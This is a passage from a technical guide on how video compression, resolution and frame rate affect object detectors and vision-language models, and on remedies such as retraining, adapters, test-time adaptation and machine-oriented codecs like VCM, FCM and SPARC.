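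*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had much less success with token probabilities. On 2,000 questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 but answered only 55.6 per cent correctly. The paper concludes that this confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept. Right answers may still have slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, for example averaging 0.9995 against 0.998, but an operator would need labelled examples to find a threshold that separates them. No single threshold worked across both of the paper's tasks, so the operator has to set one for each.

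For a person detector, this check doesn't cover missed people, because they have no box and therefore no confidence score. This is a serious gap, since missed objects are the most common error on compressed video. The tester can lower the detector's confidence threshold to see whether low-confidence boxes appear around the missed people. If they do, a lower threshold may recover some of the loss, though with more false alarms.

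## Deciding whether retraining will help, and doing it

Retraining can't restore lost detail, so an operator should estimate how much of the performance gap it could close before paying for it.

### Splitting the performance gap

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, use a formula to separate the effect of lost detail from the effect of an unprepared model. L(X, θ) is the score that a model with parameters θ, the numbers it learned in training, gets on good pictures X. X̂ stands for the compressed versions of those pictures, and θ* for the parameters that would give the highest possible score on X̂.

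L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ) = [L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ*)] + [L(X̂, θ*) − L(X̂, θ)]

The left side is the performance gap. The first bracket is the information gap and the second is the generalization gap.

A training run may not find θ*. Suppose a model scores 80 on good pictures and 60 on impaired ones, and retraining raises its score on impaired pictures to 70. Retraining has recovered 10 of the 20 lost points, but a longer run or a better method might reach 74, leaving a gap of 6. The measured gap that remains after retraining is therefore an upper bound on the information gap, and the measured improvement is a lower bound on the generalization gap.

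As with Poyser and colleagues' results, some of the measured recovery may come from the extra training alone. To check this, the operator can train a second copy for just as long on the unimpaired version of the same footage and test both copies on the impaired version. If retraining on impaired pictures raised the score from 60 to 70 and the second copy scores 62, then 8 of the 10 points come from training on impaired pictures.

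### Eleven codecs and nine models

Zhang and colleagues tested nine open vision-language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on more than a million pictures compressed with 11 codecs. The seven tasks included answering questions, writing captions and reading text. Three of the codecs were conventional: JPEG and the reference software for H.265 and its successor, H.266. Three were learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to reproduce the pixels. The other five were generative codecs, which store very little data and use a generative network to fill in plausible detail.

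The compression was extreme, with JPEG qualities of 1, 3, 5 and 6. All but the last were at or below the lowest quality Poyser and colleagues tested. The results come from models close to failure, so they are weak evidence about performance at ordinary camera settings.

The table gives the average loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over each codec's bitrates. The maximum score is 100 on SEEDBench, a test of general picture understanding, and 1,000 on OCRBench, a test of reading text.

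| Codec | Type | Loss on SEEDBench | Loss on OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Conventional | 18.0 | 335 |
| H.265 | Conventional | 8.9 | 232 |
| ELIC | Learned | 4.0 | 87 |
| RDEIC | Generative | 2.2 | 400 |
| StableCodec | Generative | 4.5 | 662 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generative codecs preserve general content well at low bitrates but do badly on text. This makes sense, because a generative codec can replace a letter with a plausible but wrong one. But the averages make the difference look larger than it is, because the generative codecs ran at lower bitrates. Results for an older model, Qwen-Chat-7B, allow a fairer comparison at similar bitrates. At about 0.12 bits per pixel, its OCRBench scores were nearly the same with ELIC, which is not generative (336), and RDEIC, which is (327). At 0.21 bits per pixel, it did clearly worse with MS-ILLM, another generative codec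 (366), than with ELIC (453).

Larger models were not consistently more robust. With JPEG compression, InternVL3's loss on POPE, a test of whether models claim to see absent objects, fell from 11.4 points with 1 billion parameters to 7.3 with 8 billion, but its loss on OCRBench rose from 304 to 320. Janus-Pro lost 8.0 points on POPE with 1 billion parameters and 22.8 with 7 billion. This is partly because larger models often start from higher scores and have more to lose. Models that did better on good pictures mostly still did better on compressed ones, so a stronger model can help.

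### How much of the loss was recoverable

To measure the two gaps, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL separately for three of the codecs.

| Test and codec | Good pictures | Compressed | After fine-tuning | Recovered | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, JPEG | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 | 29.5 | 6.8 |
| POPE, ELIC | 86.2 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| POPE, MS-ILLM | 86.2 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
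| SEEDBench, JPEG | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| SEEDBench, ELIC | 73.8 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| SEEDBench, MS-ILLM | 73.8 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 2.4 | 15.3 |

How much fine-tuning helps can depend on the task, even with the same codec. With JPEG, fine-tuning recovered 81 per cent of the points lost on POPE (29.5 of 36.3) but only 28 per cent of those lost on SEEDBench (3.8 of 13.3).

The tasks probably explain much of this. POPE tests only whether a model can tell if a certain object is in the picture, which takes little detail. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, randomly removed three quarters of the image tokens, and the POPE accuracy of two models fell by only about 3 per cent. SEEDBench also tests counting objects, reading text and judging positions.

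Qwen-Chat-7B scored 75.7 on POPE at the lowest JPEG bitrate without any fine-tuning, which also suggests that the JPEG pictures still contained most of the information POPE requires. As an easy first check, an operator can run a second model on the impaired footage. If the second model does well, the detail is still there and retraining the first one is promising.

The recovery on POPE may be somewhat overstated. POPE's pictures come from COCO's 2014 validation set. Zhang and colleagues trained their adapter on more than 110,000 COCO pictures, more than the 2014 training set contains, so they probably included some of POPE's pictures. If the fine-tuning used the same collection, the model was trained on some of the test pictures, though not on the test questions.

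### Guessing or answering "no"

A score of 49.9 on a yes-or-no test looks like guessing, but POPE's scoring makes that uncertain. According to *RePOPE* (2025), a re-examination of the benchmark's labels, each of its three sets has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". Zhang and colleagues score it by F1, which ignores correct "no" answers. Very different behaviour can therefore give the same score:

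| Behaviour | "Yes" answers | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 66.7 | 50% |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Answers "yes" only when the object is clear | 18% | 50 | 66% |

The last row assumes that the model answers "yes" 540 times, 510 of them correctly. Its F1 is 2 × 510 ÷ (540 + 1,500), or 50 per cent, the same as for guessing, but it makes far fewer errors.

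A shift towards "no" seems the more likely explanation. When Lan and colleagues covered the object they were asking about with a black box, the share of "yes" answers from Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 93 to 44 per cent. Heavy compression may hide objects in a similar way. Checking this requires the share of "yes" answers, because the F1 score alone can't distinguish the explanations. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) lists that share among the benchmark's own measures.

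If the model has become too cautious but still gives "yes" a higher probability when the object is present than when it is absent, the operator could recover part of the lost performance without retraining by lowering the threshold for a "yes". If the model is guessing, a new threshold won't help.

Multiple-choice tests have their own biases. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that blurring the pictures lowered accuracy and strengthened the models' preference for longer answers. When the options included "none of the above", InternVL chose it for 85 to 97 per cent of the blurred pictures and Qwen for only 5 to 10 per cent. So a tester should compare both the scores and the distribution of answers on good and impaired pictures.

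### An adapter for several codecs

Zhang and colleagues also built one adapter for several codecs and bitrates. Despite the name, it is a retrained copy of the model's vision encoder. The language model stays unchanged. Training works as follows:

1. The software compresses each training picture with JPEG, ELIC or MS-ILLM at one of four strengths, which gives 12 combinations.
2. It turns the combination's number into a list of learned values and adds them to the position information of every patch. This tells the encoder what kind of damage to expect.
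3. The original encoder processes the good picture, and the copy processes the compressed one.
4. Training adjusts the copy to reduce the mean squared difference between the two sets of features. If the original encoder's features are 0.8 and 0.1 and the copy's are 0.5 and 0.3, the difference is (0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 2, or 0.065.

This needs no labels, so an operator can use ordinary footage. It also gives the model no practice in answering benchmark questions, so the gains are less likely to come from general improvement at the task. The table shows the average losses and gains for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The adapter was not trained on H.265, so the experimenters identified those pictures to it as JPEGs.

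| Test | Loss from JPEG | Gain from adapter | Loss from H.265 | Gain from adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 17.8 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| GQA (visual reasoning) | 14.3 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| SEEDBench | 19.1 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| OCRBench | 339 | 53 | 242 | 2 |

For JPEG, the adapter recovered about two thirds of the performance lost on SEEDBench, whereas the earlier fine-tuning had recovered only 28 per cent. The two figures cover different mixes of JPEG qualities and perhaps different model sizes, but they show why an operator shouldn't assume that a single retraining run has recovered all it can. The adapter recovered little on text, probably because the letter strokes were gone.

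The adapter also improved every score reported for MLICpp, another unseen learned codec. For DiffEIC, an unseen generative codec, it raised three scores but slightly lowered those on SEEDBench, GQA and the perception test MME.

An operator often won't know the codec, for example when a recorder has re-encoded the video. Without information about the codec or compression strength, the average gain for JPEG fell from 12.6 to 11.9 points on POPE and from 12.9 to 11.0 on SEEDBench. But this version may lower scores on lightly compressed pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learns to correct severe damage and then applies the same correction to lightly damaged pictures. An adapter for the example camera should therefore train on the camera's own range of quality.

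### Choosing the training pictures

The audit of the deployed video shows what range of impairments to include in retraining. Matching the kind of compression may matter more than matching its exact strength. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, trained a detector of manipulated face videos on either real H.264 video or JPEG versions of the same frames with the same average pixel error. On H.264 video at CRF 40, training on H.264 gave an AUC 7.48 points higher than training on JPEG. Including CRF 40 material in the training set added only 1.88 points. Such detectors rely on faint traces, so the codec probably matters more for them than for a person detector.

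Switching between video codecs seems less harmful. Siyavashi, Shirzad and Herglotz (2026), in *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation*, fine-tuned a network that outlines the prostate in ultrasound scans. They left 20 per cent of the training samples uncompressed so that the network would still work on good input, and compressed each of the others with H.264, H.265 or AV1 at one of six CRF values, choosing both the codec and the value at random.

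On H.264 video at CRF 43, fine-tuning raised the Dice score (twice the overlap of two shapes divided by the sum of their sizes) from 0.63 to about 0.79. A network trained only on H.265 and AV1 reached about 0.78 on the same video, so most of the benefit carried over to a codec it had not trained on. H.264, H.265 and AV1 all predict blocks from earlier frames and smooth the block borders, while JPEG does neither. This may explain why JPEG was a poor substitute for H.264 in the face-video test.

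Keeping 20 per cent good input did not fully protect accuracy on good video. The fine-tuned network scored about 0.83 at most bitrates, compared with 0.86 for the original network at CRF 18. Siyavashi and colleagues call this loss small, but they had set 0.84 as the lowest acceptable average. The original network meets that standard with H.264 up to CRF 28, while the fine-tuned one falls just short at every setting. The fine-tuned network is the better choice only for video at about CRF 33 or above.

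Compressing the training videos need not reduce accuracy if their quality remains high. *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training* (2026) found no statistically significant change in the success of robot-control models when the training data was compressed to about a hundredth of its original size. It also suggests that moderate compression may help a vision-language model by making the training videos more like the test videos.

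For resolution, the evidence favours retraining at the sizes the camera will deliver over retraining at a wide random range. FixRes gained accuracy by retraining only the last layers at the test size. In *Res-Bench*, fine-tuning at mixed sizes barely reduced the model's sensitivity to picture size. In the maize study, adding sharp near pictures to the shrunken ones lowered the score on real distant plants. The evidence on frame rate is thinner. Pegia and colleagues' retrieval systems lost little performance when trained on three frames per second, but finding a film clip rarely depends on exact timing.

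For the example camera, the operator could start with high-quality recordings from its real position and prepare each training clip in this order:

1. Compress the clip at full size and 30 frames per second, with a quantisation parameter drawn at random from the values measured over the week. For a night clip, use 15 frames per second.
2. Drop frames in the patterns found in the timestamps, including the long gaps.
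3. Select frames at the model's interval in seconds, and vary the starting point.
4. Resize the frames with the deployment software's own code.

About a fifth of the clips could skip the first two steps. Heavy rain at night may make up only 1 per cent of the week, so the operator may want to include it more often than it occurs. The set should also include real footage of distant people.

If compression has removed a person completely, a label at that spot teaches the detector to report people where none are visible. Marking such labels as "ignore" during training avoids this, but these people must still count as misses in the test.

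### Learning from the good version

The adapter is trained with a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output. Here the teacher processes the good picture and the student processes the impaired one. The teacher's features provide much more training information than a label such as "person".

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher and student started as the same vision transformer, and the teacher stayed fixed. The student learned to match the teacher's summary of the whole picture, features for each patch and weighting of the patches. It was then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on labelled, distorted pictures. The table gives accuracy on 100 kinds of object.

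| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate blur | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Strong blur | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| Strong noise | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3% | 81.9% |

The simplest version, which matched only the summary of the whole picture, brought most of the benefit, reaching 83.6 per cent under strong blur. Distillation was most useful when few labels were available. But the student had 25 more rounds of training on distorted pictures than the comparison model, which may account for part of the gain. Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each distortion and did not test compression.

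An object detector's average score can rise even when it misses objects it would otherwise have found. In *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, Pham (2026) trained a student detector on artificially degraded driving images, using a teacher that received the clean versions. Detection improved overall, but the student missed some objects that a detector trained without the teacher had found. Several more specialised training objectives did not reliably improve on the basic method.

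After retraining, the operator should repeat the matched test on both the impaired and good versions of the footage, count improvements and regressions, and check each important group separately. The test footage must come from days that are not in the training set.

### Adapting the model while it runs

The simplest kind of test-time adaptation uses the incoming pictures to recalculate the averages and spreads by which some networks normalise their internal values. TENT does this too, and also changes a small set of parameters to make the predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

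entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each class. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Lowering entropy helps if the most probable class is usually right. If it is usually wrong, TENT makes the model more confident in its errors.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested an image classifier on tiny images with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, and from 56.5 to 81.4 per cent at the highest strength. Recalculating the averages and spreads alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points, so training the classifier to be more confident added little. Each method lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, all mild ones where the classifier was already about 90 per cent accurate. TENT's failure on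 decoder differences fits this pattern.

The test also used batches of 200 pictures with a mix of classes, whereas a fixed camera may send 200 nearly identical frames of an empty yard. Adapting to such a batch could make the model worse at recognising the first person who walks in.

The results differ for CLIP, which matches pictures with text. In *CAMA* (2026), strong noise made CLIP assign too many pictures to one class, and TENT made this worse, leaving accuracy lower than without adaptation. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that under noise, CLIP put around 20 per cent of pictures into one of 1,000 classes. The figure was below 1 per cent with JPEG compression and pixelation, so this collapse is mainly a problem with noise. *Mint* (2025) attributes CLIP's loss of accuracy to an encoder that represents the damage along with the content, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. Its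 remedy keeps running averages so it can work with small batches.

Vision-language models that answer in words have gained very little from test-time adaptation so far. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on pictures with the same 15 kinds of damage. The method shifts and rescales the vision encoder's internal values so that their average and spread match those for good pictures. The damage lowered the models' scores by 8 to 12 points, and the better version of the method recovered only 1.0 to 1.6. It helped most with low contrast, raising scores by 5.7 points, but it raised them by only 0.1 with pixelation and lowered them by 1.1 with JPEG compression.

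This seems to be because low contrast changes the whole picture in a similar way, while compression changes each patch differently. The same correction applied to every picture can't undo such changes. Even a small network trained on matched pairs of good and damaged pictures recovered at most a quarter of the loss when it had to correct each token separately. Operators of vision-language models should therefore prefer retraining in advance for compression and low resolution.

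### Choosing between retraining and better input

The choice depends on which version of the system reaches the pass mark. After a trial retraining, the operator can compare the results on the same test items:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The original model passes on the impaired video | Change nothing |
| The retrained model passes on both the impaired and the good video | Retrain |
| The retrained model fails on the impaired video, but the original passes on the good video | Improve the input |
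| Both fail | Get more detail than the reference has, or change the model |

When either better input or retraining would work, improving the input is often simpler. Raising a camera's bitrate takes minutes, while retraining has to be repeated whenever the operator changes the model. For some losses, there is no need to test retraining. For example, if an event falls between two sampled frames, only a higher sampling rate can help.

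The better remedy varies between published comparisons. *A Preprocessing Framework for Video Machine Vision under Compression* (2025) preprocessed video for machine use before encoding it. This saved 17.6 per cent of the bitrate at equal accuracy for one action-recognition model, while fine-tuning the model on compressed video saved 5.1 per cent. The preprocessing was the paper's own method, so the comparison may favour it. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order on POPE. Adjusting a learned codec to suit the model gained 0.2 points, their adapter gained 2.4, and both together gained 3.0. The two remedies address different parts of the performance gap, so an operator can combine them.

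In the invented results for the example camera, the model found 60 per cent of the smaller figures in the reference and 40 per cent in the impaired version. Even if retraining closed that gap, the model would still be 30 points short of a 90 per cent pass mark, so the smaller figures need more pixels before the model is retrained. A lens that covers 40 m of the scene instead of 80 would double their height in the image the model receives, but would lose half the view.

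## Improving the picture before it reaches the model

An operator can preserve detail at the camera and the encoder. After the encoder discards detail, software can only make the picture look more like the model's training pictures, which helps some models and harms others.

### Dividing up the bitrate

At 4 Mbit/s, the example camera has 0.064 bits for each pixel. Recording 15 frames per second instead of 30 would raise this to 0.129, and recording 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames per second would raise it to 0.145. To show how much data describes the person 40 m away, the last column of the table multiplies bits per pixel by the area of the person's box, which is 41 by 12 pixels in the full-size picture.

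| Setting at 4 Mbit/s | Bits per pixel | Height of the person | Bits for the person in each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080, 30 frames per second | 0.064 | 41 pixels | 32 |
| 1920 × 1080, 15 frames per second | 0.129 | 41 pixels | 63 |
| 1280 × 720, 30 frames per second | 0.145 | 27 pixels | 32 |
| 1920 × 1080, 30 frames per second, lens covering 40 m instead of 80 | 0.064 | 82 pixels | 126 |

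The real figure is higher than thirty-two bits (four bytes), because an encoder uses more bits for a moving person than for a still wall. But the comparison shows that a smaller picture spreads the same amount of data for the person over fewer pixels. This reduces blocking and ringing but leaves the model less than half as many pixels to work with.

At a fixed bitrate, halving the frame rate doubles the average bits per frame but doesn't double the quality, because the removed frames took few bits. Suppose one second of video takes 1 Mbit for a self-contained frame and 3 Mbit for the other 29. Dropping every second frame leaves 14 of those 29, and objects move twice as far between frames. If each of the 14 therefore takes 50 per cent more data, the second needs 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 Mbit for the same quality as before. The original 4 Mbit is about 26 per cent more than that. In O'Byrne and colleagues'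 surveillance videos, the bitrate roughly halved with every increase of 6 in CRF, so 26 per cent more data would make the rounding step only about a fifth smaller.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a more extreme case. Their robots send a picture only once every several movements, and so much changes in between that consecutive frames lack the continuity video codecs rely on.

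For detection, sending a smaller picture is often a good choice. A detector that shrinks every frame to 640 pixels wide loses little if the camera sends 1280 instead of 1920. It may also gain little, since O'Byrne and colleagues' detector lost almost no accuracy as the bitrate fell to an average of 0.34 Mbit/s. An operator should confirm that compression is reducing accuracy before lowering the resolution.

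For reading text, it is better to keep the full picture size and lower the frame rate. Moving text also needs a short exposure, because raising the bitrate can't remove motion blur. A van passing at 50 km/h, 40 m away, crosses the picture at 333 pixels per second, so its lettering smears over 11 pixels in an exposure of 1/30 second and over less than one pixel in 1/500 second.

Following the runner by overlap takes about 11 frames per second, so 15 is enough when every frame arrives. A single lost frame doubles the interval and briefly cuts the rate to 7.5, below what tracking needs. On an unreliable network, 1280 by 720 at 30 frames per second is safer.

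### Lens, placement and light

The narrower lens captures the person with four times as many pixels and about four times as much data, a larger gain than either change to the encoder provides. Halving the camera's distance to the person has the same effect. If the system has to watch both a gate and a wide yard, two cameras may be better than one.

Placement also affects how the encoder allocates bits. At a fixed bitrate, a tree moving in the wind leaves fewer bits for the rest of the picture, so it can help to tilt the camera until the tree is out of view. At night, a lamp lets the camera use less gain, which leaves less noise to encode. Some cameras can also raise the bitrate, up to a limit, in difficult scenes.

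### More data for the regions that matter

Many encoders can round one part of the picture more finely than the rest. If a tenth of the example camera's frame gets half the data, that region gets 0.32 bits per pixel and the rest gets 0.036. Fischer, Herglotz and Kaup (2020), in *On Intra Video Coding and In-Loop Filtering for Neural Object Detection Networks*, list several earlier systems that do this, including one that spent more bits on the areas a YOLO detector relied on.

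If a detector chooses the regions, any person it misses ends up in the part of the picture with the least data. A fixed region, such as the path to a door, avoids this. Some cameras can also crop the picture before encoding. A crop of 960 by 540 pixels keeps the pixel density of the full frame and has 0.26 bits per pixel at 4 Mbit/s.

Running the model inside the camera avoids video compression, because the model receives the frames before the encoder does. The camera then only has to send the results. Ten boxes per frame, at 20 bytes each and 30 frames per second, take 48 kbit/s. The main limit is computing power, since accurate models often need more than a camera has. Small models can also be fragile, as MCUNet was when the resizing method changed. An operator still needs pictures to check an alarm, so the camera should store or send a good-quality clip for each alarm.

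### Codecs and filters tuned for machines

A newer codec may save less data for a model than for a human viewer. Fischer and colleagues compressed 500 street pictures with H.265 and H.266. H.266 needed 22 per cent less data than H.265 at equal pixel error, but at equal mAP it saved only 6 per cent for the detector Faster R-CNN and 14 per cent for Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object.

Switching off two of H.266's three picture-cleaning filters saved a further 6.4 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 2.9 per cent for Mask R-CNN. Only the filter that smooths block borders was worth keeping, so false block edges seem to harm detectors more than the errors the other two filters correct. The experiment used single frames, so savings in video may differ.

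An ordinary encoder balances the error in the pixels against the amount of data. A codec tuned for machines puts the model's own error into that balance. *A Preprocessing Framework for Video Machine Vision under Compression*, whose method saved more data than fine-tuning did, trains a network to alter the video before encoding so as to minimise this quantity:

L = α × (L_D + λ × L_R) + L_Acc

L_D is the pixel error, L_R is the estimated amount of data, and L_Acc is the error of the recognition model. The coefficients α and λ set the relative weights of these terms. One branch of the preprocessor detects patterns within each frame and another detects patterns across frames. The network adds the branches' combined output to the original picture.

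Training requires knowing how a small change to the picture would affect L. A real codec prevents this calculation because it rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same. Training therefore uses a simplified imitation of a codec, in which small changes do affect the output. The recognition model stays fixed, and the tests use real H.264 and H.265 encoders.

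At equal accuracy, the preprocessor saved 12 to 19 per cent of the data for six action-recognition networks and 12 to 17 per cent for four object trackers. It also saved 5 to 6 per cent at equal VMAF, so the pictures did not look worse to people. But each recognition network needed its own preprocessor, which would have to run before the camera's encoder. The tests also used quantisation parameters from 30 to 50, so they provide little evidence about lightly compressed video. The largest saving, 19 per cent, would at best have about the same effect as raising the example camera's bitrate from 4 to 4.9 Mbit/s.

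### Sending video or features

MPEG, the group behind many video standards, is developing two standards for pictures that only machines will analyse. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) describes how both work.

Video Coding for Machines (VCM) still sends video. Before an ordinary codec compresses it, the VCM encoder can drop frames that add little, shrink the picture, simplify the background and use fewer brightness levels. It can find frames to drop by tracking objects and measuring how much their bounding boxes overlap from one frame to the next. The receiver reverses these steps, enlarging the picture and filling in the dropped frames with a neural network, then runs the whole model.

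Feature Coding for Machines (FCM) splits the model in two. The camera runs the first layers and sends their output, called features, and a server runs the rest. Features are grids of numbers that describe edges, shapes and parts of objects rather than colours. They often take up more space than the picture itself, so the encoder compresses them in several steps:

1. A small network reduces the features to a more compact set.
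2. The encoder drops the grids that matter least for this picture.
3. It arranges the others side by side like tiles in one large frame.
4. It converts the values to whole numbers, usually of 10 bits, and compresses the frame with an ordinary video codec.

Compression can shift the values, so the encoder also sends their original mean and spread (standard deviation). Suppose these are 0.50 and 0.20, and the decoded values have a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.16. The decoder then turns a value of 0.61 into 0.20 × (0.61 − 0.45) ÷ 0.16 + 0.50, or 0.70. This corrects the overall shift but not the errors in individual values.

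In one set of detection tests, the model scored 63.7 mAP (out of 100) without compression. With FCM, it scored about 62 at 1.0 to 1.9 Mbit/s, while ordinary video needed 7.8 to 22 Mbit/s for a similar score. With VCM, it reached only 51 at more than 4.1 Mbit/s. On average across all the detection videos, FCM needed 31 to 71 per cent less data than VCM for the same accuracy, depending on the encoder's settings.

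In tracking, however, FCM needed 15 to 18 per cent more data than VCM on average with two of the three settings, and individual videos ranged from 43 per cent less to 111 per cent more. VCM did well at high bitrates but lost accuracy sharply below 0.3 Mbit/s. An operator can't assume that sending features is always the better choice. Eimon and colleagues contributed a tool to FCM, so an independent comparison would be useful.

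They conclude that the choice of codec inside FCM has little effect, so existing hardware can be used. That holds for H.265, which needed only 1.4 per cent more data than H.266. But H.264 needed 32 per cent more on average, and up to 51 per cent more for detection, which matters for a camera that has only an H.264 chip.

The disadvantage of features is that people can't check them. *Machines Serve Human* (2025) explains that feature coding cannot recover the picture detail that human viewers need. A security guard who receives an alarm would need a separate video to check it. The camera and the server must also run matching halves of the same model. ACM SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* lists as an open question whether an operator can upgrade the server's half without replacing the half already installed in the cameras. *Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines* (2025) argues that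 VCM methods, too, have a limit, because they depend on hand-made tools and add-on modules, which makes it hard to fit the whole coding process to video understanding.

VCM is closer to completion. It became a Draft International Standard in January 2026, according to MPEG's *Video coding for machines reaches a new milestone*. Multimedia Communication's *MPEG news* (2026) reported on 10 November that at MPEG's 156th meeting, in Hangzhou, VCM advanced to Final Draft International Standard, the last stage before publication, and FCM to Draft International Standard. Work on how to store and stream both formats is still preliminary.

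MPEG expects FCM to run on existing chips, but an operator buying cameras now should not count on either standard. A 21-page technical report from ISO/IEC (2026) is of more immediate use. It covers adjusting encoders and receiving systems for machine analysis.

### SPARC and robot control

Kim and colleagues built SPARC, a learned codec for robots whose cameras and computer are in different places. The computer runs a vision-language-action model, which takes pictures and a written instruction and returns the robot's movements.

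SPARC builds on the generative codec MS-ILLM. The encoder turns each picture into a grid of numbers, and a small network uses the current and previous pictures to select which numbers to send. The receiver can derive the same selection from other transmitted data, so the selection takes no extra bits. The receiver sets the missing numbers to zero and rebuilds the picture.

Training adjusts the selector and the decoder to reduce both the error in the robot's movements and the amount of data. A plain penalty on data would make the selector less likely to send rare patterns, because these take the most bits, and a rare pattern may be the object the robot has to grasp. SPARC therefore raises each number's bit count to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales the total. With a power of 0.4, a number that takes 32 bits counts only 4 times as much as one that takes 1 bit.

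The selector seems to find the important regions. Covering the 30 per cent of the picture to which it gave the most data lowered the robot's success rate from 57 to 3 per cent, whereas covering random regions of the same size lowered it to about 36 per cent.

RoboCasa365 is a set of simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving food to a cabinet. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded under different network conditions.

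| Network | JPEG | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 38.7 | 57.2 |
| 500 kbit/s | 6.1 | 49.0 |
| 300 kbit/s | 2.2 | 49.8 |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.0 | 50.7 |
| 50 kbit/s | 1.7 | 49.9 |
| Round-trip delay of 250 ms | 30.2 | 49.0 |
| Round-trip delay of 500 ms | 18.7 | 39.9 |
| 30% of frames dropped | 37.6 | 52.3 |

JPEG scores much worse on slow links almost entirely because of delay. The JPEG pictures had between 1.05 and 1.08 bits per pixel at every bandwidth, so their quality hardly changed. Without a network limit, lower picture quality reduced JPEG's score by only about 2 points compared with uncompressed pictures, whereas the delay on a 100 kbit/s link reduced it by about 37.

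The file sizes explain this. A JPEG of 256 by 256 pixels at 1.08 bits per pixel has about 71,000 bits and takes 0.7 seconds to send at 100 kbit/s, while SPARC's version has about 3,500 bits and takes 0.035 seconds. At 500 kbit/s a single JPEG takes 0.14 seconds, yet JPEG did worse at that speed than with a constant delay of half a second. Pictures were probably queuing, each arriving later than the last. Dropping almost a third of the frames did little harm by comparison, so on a slow link it may be better to discard old pictures than to deliver them late.

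The comparison favours SPARC in two ways. The bandwidth test kept the JPEG quality fixed, although an operator with a slow link would normally lower it first. The robot also succeeded more often with SPARC than with uncompressed pictures, in 57 per cent of attempts compared with 41, although compression can't add information about the scene. SPARC's decoder was trained on the robot model's errors, so some of its advantage probably comes from adapting the pictures to that model. With MS-ILLM's original encoder and decoder, the robot succeeded in only 34 per cent of attempts at 0.085 bits per pixel.

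SPARC is also slow to compute. Encoding and decoding took 125 ms with a laptop processor at the robot's end, compared with 0.5 ms for JPEG. In the tests with a real robot arm, each picture had to arrive within 333 ms. At 500 kbit/s, a high-quality JPEG took 447 ms and missed that deadline, while SPARC took 140 ms. At 2 Mbit/s, JPEG took 56 ms and SPARC 129 ms. JPEG therefore arrives sooner on links faster than about 1 Mbit/s. The example camera already has a 4 Mbit/s link, so a codec like SPARC would make sense only if many cameras had to share it.

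### Why repair can't bring detail back

Artifact removal is meant to remove blocking, ringing and other compression errors after decoding. Super-resolution enlarges a picture and adds fine detail. Both usually use a neural network that learns from pairs of good and impaired pictures what the good version of a given pattern tends to look like.

That knowledge is about pictures in general, so it can't always recover what was in a particular one. At JPEG quality 15, the block with the arm and the faint shadow decodes to exactly the same 64 pixels as it would without the shadow, so no program that receives only this block can determine which version the camera captured.

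Suppose 30 per cent of such blocks had a shadow. A network trained to minimise the average squared error would add a shadow at 30 per cent of its real strength to every block. A generative network is trained to produce realistic pictures, so it might draw a full shadow in a random 30 per cent of blocks. It would be wrong 42 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7 × 2), while a program that never drew a shadow would be wrong only 30 per cent of the time. The generative network's errors would also be harder to notice.

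Neighbouring blocks in a real picture can provide clues, but not enough to recover a number plate whose characters are 2 pixels tall. Super-resolution might produce a sharp, readable plate with the wrong number, much as generative codecs can replace letters. Operators who use repaired pictures should keep the originals and never treat an enlarged face or number plate as evidence of identity.

Combining several frames, by contrast, can recover real detail. If a van moves by a fraction of a pixel between frames, each frame samples its lettering at slightly different points, so together the frames can show more detail than any one of them. This works best on lightly compressed video, because when the encoder repeats an old block, the new frame contains no new sample of that area.

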